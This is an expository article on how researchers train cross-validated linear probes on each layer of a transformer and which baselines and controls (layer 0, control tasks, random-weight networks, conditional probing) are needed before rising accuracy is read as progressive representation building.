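# Cross-validated probe accuracy across layers as evidence of how a transformer builds its representations

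## How probe accuracy is measured at each layer, and what is inferred from it

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations to test whether they predict some property of the input. When probing transformers, researchers usually train a separate probe on each layer's activations, measure its accuracy on examples it has not seen, and plot accuracy against depth. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced this procedure for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. The plot, called an accuracy profile, often starts low and climbs, and many researchers interpret the climb as the network building up a representation of the property over successive layers.

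### Tokens, blocks and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table called the embedding turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks that share one design but have different weights. Each block has an attention part followed by a small feed-forward network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each part takes the current vectors as input and adds its output to them. Attention moves information between positions, while the MLP works on each position separately. After the last block, a final matrix turns each vector into scores for the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described this arrangement in the terms that interpretability researchers now commonly use.

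The vector at each position, to which every block adds its output, is the residual stream. Write $x_l$ for this vector after $l$ blocks and $B_{l+1}$ for whatever the next block adds. Then

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + B_{l+1}.$$

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, unroll the recursion into a sum. Apart from a rescaling step that they leave out of the notation, it comes to

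$$x_l = x_0 + B_1 + B_2 + \dots + B_l,$$

where $x_0$ is the embedding. So the vector at layer 20 differs from the vector at layer 19 by exactly one block's output. Elhage and colleagues add that information written into the stream stays there unless a later block removes it. The output of a block at one position can still depend on the whole text up to that position, because attention brings in material from the earlier tokens.

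Activations are the values a network computes while processing an input. In layer-wise probing, the term nearly always means the residual-stream vector at some position after some block. Layer 0 is the embedding, before any block has run, and each later layer is one block, so a model with 32 blocks has 33 layers to probe. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* uses the same count. It describes the most widely used software library for such models, which returns one set of vectors for the embeddings and one for the output of each block. Some authors number the first block's output 0, a difference that is easy to miss when comparing two plots.

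The researcher also has to choose which token position to probe. In most language models, each position receives information only from itself and earlier tokens, so only the last position can carry information from the entire prompt, and many studies probe there. Others average over several positions, such as the last eight tokens of the prompt in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026).

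### The probe

A probe takes one activation vector $h$ and returns a probability for each possible label. Alain and Bengio write it as

$$f(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b).$$

The matrix $W$ holds one row of weights per label, and $b$ holds one number per label, so $Wh + b$ gives each label a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. With two labels this is ordinary logistic regression. If $w$ is the difference between the two rows of $W$, and $c$ the difference between the two entries of $b$, the probability of the first label is

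$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + c)}}.$$

The probe predicts the first label when $w \cdot h + c$ is positive. This rule divides the space of activations in two with a flat boundary, so the probe is called linear.

Fitting the probe means choosing $W$ and $b$ so that the probabilities match the labels of the training examples. The model's weights stay frozen, so the probe does not affect the model's output. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many locations at once. They also point out that the fitting problem is convex, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. With the usual penalty on large weights, there is exactly one best solution, so differences between layers should not come from chance in training the probe.

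### One hundred prompts, five folds, 33 layers

Suppose a researcher has 100 short statements, 50 true and 50 false, each ending in a full stop, and a model with 32 blocks whose residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide. The researcher wants to know at which layers the activations at the full stop distinguish true statements from false ones.

The researcher runs the model once on each statement and saves the vector at the full stop for layer 0 and after every block. This gives 33 vectors per statement, 3,300 in all, and the rest of the analysis uses only these vectors.

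A probe has to be scored on statements it was not trained on. With 4,096 weights and only 100 vectors per layer, some flat boundary will almost always separate the two labels perfectly, even if the labels were assigned at random, so accuracy on the training data is uninformative. K-fold cross-validation keeps the training and test statements separate for each probe while still using every statement for both purposes. The researcher shuffles the statements into five parts, or folds, of 20, with ten true and ten false statements in each. At layer 12, for example, the first probe is trained on folds 2 to 5 (80 statements) and tested on fold 1. The second is trained on every fold except fold 2 and tested on fold 2, and so on, until five probes have been trained and every statement has been used for testing exactly once.

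Suppose the five probes classify 14, 16, 15, 17 and 13 of their 20 statements correctly. The fold accuracies are then 0.70, 0.80, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.65, and their average, 0.75, is the value plotted for layer 12. The fold spread is the standard deviation of the five accuracies, which is 0.07 when dividing by five and 0.08 when dividing by four. One more correct classification raises a fold's accuracy by five percentage points and the average by one.

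The researcher repeats this at all 33 layers, fitting 33 × 5 = 165 probes and averaging the five accuracies at each layer. The profile plots average accuracy against layer number, from 0 to 32, with a line joining the 33 points. An error bar or shaded band usually extends one fold spread above and below the line. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports its probe results this way, as a mean plus or minus the standard deviation across five folds. With test sets of 20, fold scores vary by several percentage points through chance alone, so wide bars are normal.

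A horizontal line marks the chance level, the score a classifier would get without using the activations. For two equally common labels, it is 0.5. When the labels are unbalanced, always guessing the more common one scores above 0.5, so researchers either draw the line higher or switch to a measure that corrects for the imbalance, such as balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two labels). With more labels, the chance level falls. *Reading Between the Layers* (Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) compares tasks with between two and a thousand labels, and rescales each accuracy as a fraction of the distance from chance to perfect accuracy. On that scale, 75% in a two-label task counts as 0.5.

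Whether the 33 numbers are comparable depends on a few details of how the probes are trained and tested. In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026) describe a careful procedure for Gemma-4-12B, a Google model with 48 blocks that takes in raw sound. They use the same folds at all 49 layers, so that no layer gets an easier split than another. They rescale the activations with statistics from the training folds only, so that the test examples don't influence the probe's training. Where the task allows it, they also use grouped folds, which keep each speaker's recordings on one side of every split. In the example with true and false statements, grouping would keep "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" on the same side.

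A published study of almost the same dimensions as the example is Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*. It takes 100 prompts that ask Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for something mildly at odds with its trained values, such as a message with an unkind premise. The model answered 42 of them with a clarifying question and 58 in other ways. Logistic-regression probes with five folds then predict, from the activation at the last prompt token, which of the two will happen. Balanced accuracy is 0.63 at the first layer measured and 0.74 at layer 20, and it levels off between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. (The paper numbers that first layer 0, but it is probably the output of the first block. The study samples every fourth of 80 layers, and a count starting from the embedding would have ended at 80, not 76.)

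### From the profile to a claim about the network

Imagine that the profile for the 100 statements begins at 0.50, reaches 0.60 at layer 8 and 0.86 at layer 20, and stays near there to the end. The tempting summary is that the model works out whether a statement is true somewhere between layers 8 and 20. To get there from the 33 averages, one needs four premises:

1. The average over the folds is close to the accuracy that the probe would reach on new examples of the same kind.
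2. The differences between layers are larger than the error in measuring them.
3. The accuracy comes from what the layers computed, and not from the input words alone or from the probe's own learning.
4. A rise between two layers reflects work that the blocks in between did on the property.

The conclusion is that the network builds up its representation of the property over those layers.

Several recent papers infer from rising probe accuracy that a transformer builds its representations progressively across layers. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) trained probes on GPT-2 models (2019) to identify which task an input belonged to. Accuracy rose steadily with depth in the standard model. In the medium-sized model, it rose sharply in the second half of the layers and came close to 90% in the last ones. The paper takes this to suggest that larger and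 deeper models "progressively refine and separate task structure". *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) concludes that each layer "cumulatively enriches the representation" in transformers that make predictions from tables of data. It has somewhat more evidence than rising accuracy, since it also tests probes on layers they weren't trained on. Probes trained on early layers work better on later layers than probes trained on later layers do on early ones.

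Karki and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from probe accuracy in their study of image transformers. In CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, accuracy begins to rise steeply at about 40% of the depth for probes that detect objects in photographs, and at about 60% for probes that detect words rendered as images. Probes that have to transfer between photographs and words improve only in the last tenth. Karki and colleagues take this order as a sign that the link between word and picture depends on the two earlier abilities, but the accuracy curves alone show only the order.

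Most controls in this literature are meant to protect the third premise. To check whether the probe has simply learned from its training examples, researchers shuffle the labels and rerun the whole procedure. Any accuracy that remains cannot come from a relation between activations and labels. Rahul and colleagues do this at every layer, and Jalal-Kamali does it 200 times per layer. To check whether the accuracy comes from the input words, researchers usually use a layer-0 baseline, which is the accuracy of the same probe on the embeddings. In the audio model, probes for speech sounds (57 classes) score 0.04 at layer 0 and 0.646 at layer 11, on a measure that runs from 0 to 1. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) relies heavily on this check. Its probes test for a representation of errors in a 16-block model and are scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive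 example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). The average is 0.517 at layer 0 and 0.983 around layer 6, and the paper takes the near-chance score at layer 0 as confirmation that the middle layers compute the signal.

The significance of a chance score at layer 0 depends on the token position, though. In the running example, every statement ends in a full stop. Unless the model adds position information to its embeddings, as GPT-2 does, all 100 vectors at layer 0 are identical. The probe must score exactly 0.50 there, even if a single word earlier in the sentence gives the answer away. By layer 1, attention may have copied that word to the full stop, in which case accuracy will rise even though the model has not judged whether the statement is true. A fairer baseline lets the classifier use all the words. *Represented but misread* (2026), which tests whether activations carry information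 about who wrote a text, compares its probes with classifiers trained on short sequences of characters and words, on 14 surface statistics such as sentence length, and on the average embedding of all the tokens. Jalal-Kamali's control is a second, much smaller model that never produced the answers in question. Probes on its activations reach 0.72, so a good part of the 0.87 in the large model probably reflects how ambiguous the prompts are.

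The four premises do not show that the model uses what the probe finds, a stronger claim that writers often add to the conclusion. One such claim is that the model's estimate of a statement's truth affects its reply. The probe is a separate classifier, fitted afterwards to saved vectors, and it would score just as well if the direction $w$ had no effect on later blocks. Barez and colleagues list comparing encoding strength across layers as an appropriate use of probing, and concluding that the model uses the property as an inappropriate one. Rahul and colleagues call their profiles descriptive for the same reason. Jalal-Kamali also makes a causal claim about the model's clarifying questions, based on separate experiments that add a direction to the residual stream, or remove it, and count how often the behaviour occurs.

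## What the accuracy at one layer measures

Suppose the probes' 75% accuracy at layer 12 in the running example is exact, so that any new batch of similar statements would give 75% again. Layer 12 then contains information about whether a statement is true. This doesn't distinguish it from any other layer, because the embeddings of the whole statement contain at least as much information. The accuracy measures how much of that information a linear probe can extract, and several things besides the model's own computation can raise the accuracy.

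### Why deeper layers never hold more information

In information theory, the mutual information between a label $Y$ and a representation $R$ is

$$I(Y;R) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R).$$

$H(Y)$ is the entropy of the label, which is the uncertainty about it, in bits, before $R$ is known. A label with two equally common values has an entropy of one bit. $H(Y \mid R)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once $R$ is known. If some function, however complex, can recover something about the label from the activations, the mutual information is above zero and the information is present.

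Now write $X_l$ for the vectors at all token positions after $l$ blocks. Block $l+1$ computes $X_{l+1}$ from $X_l$ and nothing else, so the data processing inequality applies:

$$I(Y;X_{l+1}) \le I(Y;X_l).$$

The reason is simple. Whatever a function can recover from $X_{l+1}$, a longer function can recover from $X_l$ by running the block first.

Whether a photo shows a lion is at most one bit of information, and the pixels contain all of it. A layer can only keep that information or lose some of it. Yet Alain and Bengio found that probes on the deeper layers of their image classifiers made fewer errors. To explain this, they compare a picture of a lion printed as an image with the same picture printed as the raw bytes of a file. The bytes hold more information, but a person could recognize the lion quickly only from the image. Alain and Bengio conclude that networks produce representations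 that are convenient to compute with, and that information content is the wrong measure of this.

Language models may lose no information about the text from layer to layer. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, study BERT, a Google model from 2018 that processes all the words of a sentence together. They assume that no two words in context ever receive exactly the same vector. Ignoring rounding, one can then in principle reconstruct the sentence from the vectors, so the two carry the same information about any linguistic property. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) similarly claims that different prompts lead to different hidden states in models that process text from left to right. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) relies on a proof of this kind, whose conditions GPT-2 meets, and addresses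 how to find the text efficiently. If these claims hold, mutual information is the same at every layer for any property that the text determines, so a rise in probe accuracy across layers must reflect something else.

Researchers have drawn opposite lessons from this. Pimentel and colleagues still regard mutual information as the natural thing for a probe to estimate. They recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex, and suspect that probing may not be well grounded. They also ask for a formal definition of how easy information is to extract. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, reply that mutual information was never the goal. If we represented each sentence by a unique number, the numbers would have as much mutual information with any property as BERT's vectors do, but nobody would find them as useful.

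### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a definition that fits the results of Alain and Bengio. Fix a set $\mathcal V$ of permitted prediction functions, for example all linear probes. The uncertainty left by the best of them is

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb E\left[-\log_2 f[R](Y)\right].$$

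Here $f[R](Y)$ is the probability that $f$ assigns to the correct label after receiving $R$, $\mathbb E$ is the average over examples, and $\inf$ is the lowest value that functions in the set can approach. Usable information is the reduction in uncertainty that $R$ brings:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid R),$$

where $\varnothing$ stands for no input.

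If $\mathcal V$ contains every function, usable information is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller set, computation can create usable information, so the data processing inequality no longer holds. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. A reader without that power can predict almost nothing from it. Decrypting the message makes the information usable without adding any. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about features in machine learning, which are easier to learn from than raw word sequences although they add no information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a representation that encodes a label in a highly nonlinear form and so has high total information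 but little usable information.

Blocks can't increase the information in the vectors as a whole, but they can increase how much of it a linear probe can read. That amount also depends on the probe. Enlarging the set of allowed probes $\mathcal V$ can lower the remaining uncertainty but never raise it, so a small neural network may be able to read something that a linear probe can't.

Accuracy is also a rough stand-in for usable information. Suppose the best linear probe at each of two layers is right 90% of the time on two equally common labels. At one layer, the probe is 90% confident in every prediction, and the formula gives 0.53 bits. At the other, it is certain and correct on half the examples and 80% confident on the rest, which gives 0.64 bits. An accuracy profile would show both layers at the same height.

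### Exclusive-or by hand

An activation can fully determine a label that no linear probe can reliably recover. Suppose an activation consists of two features, $a$ and $b$, each either 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. Let the label be their product, which is 1 when the features agree and −1 when they differ. This is the exclusive-or function, up to a choice of sign.

| $a$ | $b$ | Label $ab$ | $a+b-1$ | $\lvert a+b\rvert-1$ |
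|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −3 | 1 |

Logistic regression gives each case a score $s = w_1a + w_2b + c$ and minimises the average of $\log(1+e^{-ys})$, where $y$ is the label. When all three parameters are zero, the slope of the loss in the direction of $w_1$ is minus one half times the average of $ya$, which is zero because $ya = a^2b = b$. The slopes for $w_2$ and $c$ are zero by similar calculations. The loss is convex, so this point is its minimum. The fitted probe therefore assigns probability 0.5 to both labels in every case. Its usable information is zero bits, although the two features determine the label and their mutual information with it is one bit.

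A linear rule chosen to minimize the number of errors, rather than the logistic loss, can do better. Predicting 1 when $a+b-1$ is positive gets three of the four cases right, as the fourth column shows. No linear rule gets all four right, because the scores of the two cases labelled 1 and the scores of the two cases labelled −1 both add up to $2c$. A perfect rule would need the first sum to be positive and the second to be negative.

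Adding the product $ab$ to the activation as a third feature lets a linear probe be right every time, with weight 1 on the product and 0 on the other two features. The product adds no new information, because $a$ and $b$ determine it. An MLP can compute it with two hidden units, which output $a+b$ and $-a-b$ when these are positive and 0 otherwise. Their sum is $|a+b|$, and subtracting 1 gives $ab$, the last column of the table. A single block that writes this number into the residual stream therefore makes a label fully linearly readable when it wasn't linearly readable before.

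Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, tried the same contrast on a real model, Google's 26-block Gemma 3 1B, using activations averaged over all tokens. The post is on a personal site and covers one small model and short template sentences, so it is best taken as an illustration.

The first task was plain sentiment classification. The prompts placed positive and negative adjectives in fixed templates, with 144 prompts for training and 48 held out. None of the held-out adjectives occurred in training. Accuracy was 100% from layer 0 through most of the network and fell to about 96% to 98% in the deepest layers. The embeddings of "glorious" and "wonderful" are close together, so a probe trained on one also classifies the other correctly before any block has run.

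The second task added negation. "Wonderful" and "not terrible" count as positive, and "terrible" and "not wonderful" as negative, so the label is an exclusive-or of the adjective's polarity and the presence of "not". Probes trained on 192 prompts and tested on 64 held-out ones were exactly 50% accurate at layer 0, then 59%, 64%, 56%, 73%, 88%, 97% and 98% at layers 1 to 7, and 100% at layer 8. A classifier using only the set of words in each prompt scored at chance. When Leung retrained the probes on shuffled labels, their accuracy stayed near 50% at every layer.

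A linear rule can get three of the four combinations of polarity and negation right without combining the two, so accuracy of up to 75% at layers 1 to 4 is compatible with the model still representing them separately. Accuracy is too high for that explanation only from layer 5 onward. The shuffled-label control is also noisier than it should be. In the plain task, the gap between real and shuffled accuracy peaks at 73 percentage points at layer 3, so the shuffled probe scored about 27% where chance is 50%. Leung concludes only that the curve shows by which layer this probe can read the combined sentiment, and leaves open which parts of the model combine the two words.

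### Accuracy from the input words

Plain sentiment in Gemma shows why researchers compare every layer with layer 0. Many properties that sound abstract are largely properties of individual words. Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much more BERT's vectors reveal about parts of speech than fixed word vectors, which ignore the rest of the sentence. BERT's vectors revealed more in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, they revealed more in all eleven, but by at most 12%. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the weak result for parts of speech to the fact that few words can be more than one part of speech.

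Researchers usually apply the layer-0 baseline by subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy at each deeper layer. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that this difference can be negative even when a layer encodes exactly the information that depends on context. For example, a layer might encode only the exceptions, such as "love" used as a verb where it is more often a noun, and nothing about ordinary cases. A probe on that layer alone would do worse than a probe on the embeddings.

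Their solution, conditional probing, gives the baseline to both probes. Let $B$ be the embedding and $\phi(X)$ the activation at the layer under study. One probe receives both vectors joined end to end, and the other receives $B$ and a vector of zeros:

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;\phi(X)]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;\mathbf 0]).$$

The layer now only has to contribute what the embedding lacks. If performance is the negative of the average log loss, the difference estimates the conditional usable information,

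$$I_{\mathcal V}(\phi(X) \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B,\phi(X)).$$

The correction can change the shape of a profile. In RoBERTa, a 12-block successor to BERT from 2019, simple subtraction suggests that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing shows that only the part already available in the embeddings fades, while the part that depends on context lasts into deeper layers. For names of people and places and for sentiment, the correction makes no difference. Hewitt and colleagues also tested ELMo, a pre-transformer language model from 2018 with two layers above its word embeddings. For coarse parts of speech, subtraction gives 0.20 bits at ELMo's first layer and 0.16 at its second. Conditioning gives 0.22 and 0.20, so the drop between layers is half as large.

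Conditional probing removes only what the probe can read from $B$. If $B$ is the embedding at one position, then any neighbouring word that attention copies to that position counts as the layer's contribution. Using the average of all embeddings for $B$ avoids this, but the baseline still omits word order. An exclusive-or of two words in $B$ also counts as the layer's contribution, which is usually what the researcher wants.

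Some studies build the baseline from the text itself instead of from embeddings. *Represented but misread*, for example, used character sequences and surface statistics. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) probes for moral content that depends on combinations of words, and requires a probe on the hidden states to outperform a classifier on weighted word counts by at least ten percentage points. Karki and colleagues studied words rendered as images, where longer words are wider. They measured how well a probe could predict word length from blank rectangles of the same width as each word, and subtracted that score. Such baselines account only for shortcuts the researcher has thought of.

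### Accuracy from the probe's own learning

A probe learns from labelled examples, and some of what it learns may have little to do with how the network organises the property. Suppose a network gives every word a recognisable vector but encodes nothing about grammar. A probe trained on enough text could learn word by word that "table" is a noun and "quickly" an adverb, and it would then score well on new sentences containing the same words.

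Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how accurate a probe can be by memorising labels. In their control task for part-of-speech tagging, they assign each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random, and the word keeps that tag wherever it appears in training and testing. The network can't have learned these arbitrary tags, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

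The probes were trained on 39,832 sentences. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0. An MLP probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5, so its 0.1-point advantage on the real tags may only reflect a greater ability to memorize. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points. In a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, one MLP probe learned the arbitrary rule slightly better than the real grammar.

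Selectivity also changes the comparison between layers. These are the linear probe's results for parts of speech, together with those for an untrained network that processes ELMo's own word embeddings with random weights:

| Representation | Accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

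The first layer gives the highest accuracy, and the second is barely better than random weights. But the control column shows that a probe on the second layer is worse at identifying individual words. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the second layer's high accuracy therefore depends less on word identity and more on something ELMo learned about parts of speech. They compare a probe to a craftsperson, whose results depend on skill as well as materials, rather than to a thermometer, as Alain and Bengio do.

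Many later studies use a simpler control that shuffles the labels, so the same word may have one label in training and another in testing. Leung does this and uses "selectivity" for the difference between the real accuracy and the control accuracy. Barez and colleagues also describe control tasks as assigning random labels to inputs. But no probe, however powerful, can predict shuffled labels on new examples, so the control accuracy is at chance apart from noise, and selectivity reduces to accuracy above chance. Shuffling is still useful because it can reveal a leak between training and test data, but it doesn't measure how much the probe can memorise about words. A word-level control would have the same problem in a test like Leung's, where the held-out adjectives are all new, because the probe can't memorise their labels during training.

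A better control keeps whatever structure the probe might exploit. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), that structure is position. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will work when the researchers transplant it into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 probes at the layers studied beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

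Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks, which are meant to separate a representation that encodes linguistic structure from a probe that has merely learned the task. They reject this distinction because their target is mutual information, for which only the best possible prediction matters. By this standard, a probe that memorises well is a good probe. But anyone interested in linear readability has already restricted the probe, and will want to know how much that restricted probe can do by memorising.

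In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. That gap is the usual measure of selectivity, and it makes the probe the least selective of those compared, yet the probe was the most selective in the paper's other tests. The authors therefore question the assumption that accuracy on a control task comes from the probe alone. The random tags depend on the word, which the representation encodes, so a layer can score low on selectivity simply because it preserves word identity well, whatever else it encodes.

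Even high selectivity doesn't show that the network computed the property. Leung's plain-sentiment probe was much more accurate than its control, but it picked up information already in the embeddings.

### Accuracy from random features

A probe can use activations even from a network with random weights, as Alain and Bengio saw in a small network for handwritten digits. For an untrained baseline, researchers repeat the whole analysis on the same architecture with random weights. The probe's accuracy on this untrained network can't come from anything the network learned.

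*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this into a statistical test. (The title refers to a neuroscience experiment in which standard methods found brain activity related to social emotions in a dead fish.) The paper compares the accuracy of each layer in a trained network with the accuracies from $B$ randomised copies. If $k$ of the copies do at least as well, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1+k}{B+1}.$$

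With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is about 0.01.

For sentiment, the paper used 1,000 sentences from film reviews, activations averaged over each sentence, and ten-fold cross-validation. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT were far more accurate than chance, but their accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from that of probes on the randomised copies at any layer, although the trained model showed a growing advantage in the later layers. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so the average of these vectors roughly preserves the word counts of a sentence, and a linear probe can use them to learn which words tend to be positive.

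For parts of speech, only the middle layers gave higher probe accuracy than the randomised copies. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack the information. Much of it is already readable in the embeddings and remains readable after random blocks.

Its third experiment predicts the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m, a small open model. Here the random copies kept the trained embeddings, and only their blocks were randomised. The score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe accounts for. It was about 0.45 at layer 0, then fell to 0.38 by the end of the random copies and rose slightly in the trained model. By the last layers, the difference between them was far larger than chance would explain. Still, most of the trained model's score was already present before its blocks ran, whereas a comparison with guessing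 would have credited nearly all of it to the blocks.

Randomising all the weights tests whether training mattered at all, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest tests whether training the blocks mattered. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports that random versions of three recent models scored between 0.60 and 0.68 on a test of features in individual dimensions. Chance was 0.5, and the trained models scored between 0.76 and 0.84. The paper attributes the random models' above-chance scores to similarities between input embeddings that survive random processing.

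Probes on a model with random weights are much less accurate when no single word reveals the label. *Inside the Loop* (2026) studies transformers that apply the same few blocks repeatedly to follow a chain of links between nodes for several steps. The probes were applied to activations at the query's position. On an untrained model, every accuracy was within 0.008 of chance, so the trained model's accuracy must come from training.

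Probes on a trained and an untrained network may reach the same accuracy in different ways. In Hewitt and Liang's table, the untrained network nearly matches ELMo's second layer on parts of speech, but its control accuracy is ten points higher, which suggests that its probe depends more on recognising words. An earlier study they cite found that trained networks do clearly better when the probes have fewer training examples, since memorising a vocabulary takes a lot of data.

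### The last token and the average over tokens

In the running example, accuracy at the full stop is 50% at layer 0 by construction, and attention can raise it just by copying a little of an earlier word there. Suppose all 50 false statements contain the word "not", and one attention head in the first block averages over the earlier tokens. In a ten-word statement, about a tenth of what the head adds to the full stop comes from "not". That is enough for a linear probe, so accuracy can jump to nearly 100% at layer 1.

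A rise in accuracy from one layer to the next doesn't violate the data processing inequality, which applies to the vectors at all positions together. The information at a single position can increase because attention brings it in from other positions. A rise at the last token may therefore mean that information has arrived there, that a block has made it easier to read, or both. We can't tell which from the accuracy alone.

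This problem is common in chat models, whose prompts usually end in the same few template tokens whatever the user has written, and in image transformers, which often have a special summary token that starts out identical for every picture. Karki and colleagues probe this summary token alongside the average over the image's patches. An untrained baseline would expose the problem in the "not" example, because random attention also mixes earlier words into the last position. A classifier that uses all the words in the prompt would expose it too.

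Averaging over tokens makes layer 0 a fairer baseline. For sentiment, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues apply the probe to the average of the word vectors. Since the probe is linear, its score for a text of $T$ tokens with vectors $h_1,\dots,h_T$ is the average of the scores it would give to each token:

$$W\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t\right) + b = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(Wh_t+b).$$

At layer 0 this amounts to a vote among the words. If a word like "not" is enough to predict the answer, accuracy is already high, and copying that word's information to other positions raises it little. Leung's 50% accuracy on negated sentiment at layer 0 is informative because the probe had all the words available and still couldn't combine them.

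The drawback of averaging is that it can dilute the information a probe needs. If a model represents its conclusion at one token, averaging over 200 tokens gives that token a weight of only 1/200 and adds whatever varies at the other 199. A property that is easy to read at the last token may therefore be hard to read from the average. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) compares probes on averaged vectors with probes on vectors at single positions, which takes little compute and shows whether the choice matters.

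Averaged probes also depend heavily on how many texts contain the relevant word. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, probe six language models for demographic attributes such as gender. When every text contains an explicit marker, as in "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", AUROC is close to 1. It falls sharply when only a fraction $\alpha$ of the texts does. In their model of the situation, texts without a marker carry no information about the label, and when the marked texts are easy to separate, the highest possible AUROC is approximately

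$$1 - \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}.$$

With markers in three texts out of ten, the accuracy is 0.755. A more powerful probe would not raise it, because the other seven texts don't contain the information. The same layer of the same model can therefore score 1.0 on one dataset and 0.75 on another.

A probe can also learn how much weight to give each token, which is a compromise between using one token and taking a plain average. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) calls this an attention probe and uses it to predict the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions from activations during its reasoning. At its best layer, the attention probe reached 87.98% accuracy, while a linear probe reached 31.85%, only slightly better than chance. A researcher who tried only the linear probe would have found almost no sign of the answer. However, the attention probe may do some of the selecting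 and combining of tokens itself. *Reasoning Theater* concludes that the probe only reads out information, because an attention probe trained on random labels did no better than chance. That result can't establish the conclusion, since any probe fails on random labels.

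## Accuracy profiles found in language models

The expectation that transformers build their representations in order comes partly from work on BERT. Before neural networks became standard, language software was usually a pipeline of separate programs. The first labelled parts of speech, the next analysed the grammar of the sentence, and later ones found names, worked out who did what to whom, and matched pronouns to what they referred to. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), Tenney and colleagues tested BERT on eight such tasks and found that the information for them became available across its layers in roughly the same order as in the pipeline.

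They did not plot the accuracy of a separate probe at each layer. For each task, they trained a small neural network on a weighted average of all the layers,

$$h = \gamma\,(s_0h_0 + s_1h_1 + \dots + s_Lh_L),$$

where $h_l$ is a word's vector at layer $l$. Training sets the scale $\gamma$ and the weights $s_l$, which are positive and add up to 1. The average layer number under these weights, $\sum_l l\,s_l$, shows how deep the layers are that the probe relies on when it can use any of them.

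Their second measure comes closer to an accuracy profile. It uses a series of probes, the first with access to layer 0 only, the next to layers 0 and 1, and so on. If $\Delta_l$ is the improvement in score when layer $l$ joins the mix, the expected layer is

$$\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l\,\Delta_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Delta_l}.$$

Each layer gets credit only for what it adds to the layers before it, so no later layer gets credit for information the probe could already read from the embeddings. But the cumulative score is unlikely to fall, because a probe can ignore layers that don't help. If a property were easy to read at layer 5 and unreadable by layer 20, the score would climb until layer 5 and then stay level. The pipeline result therefore shows when information first becomes available, but not how well a probe would do on any single layer.

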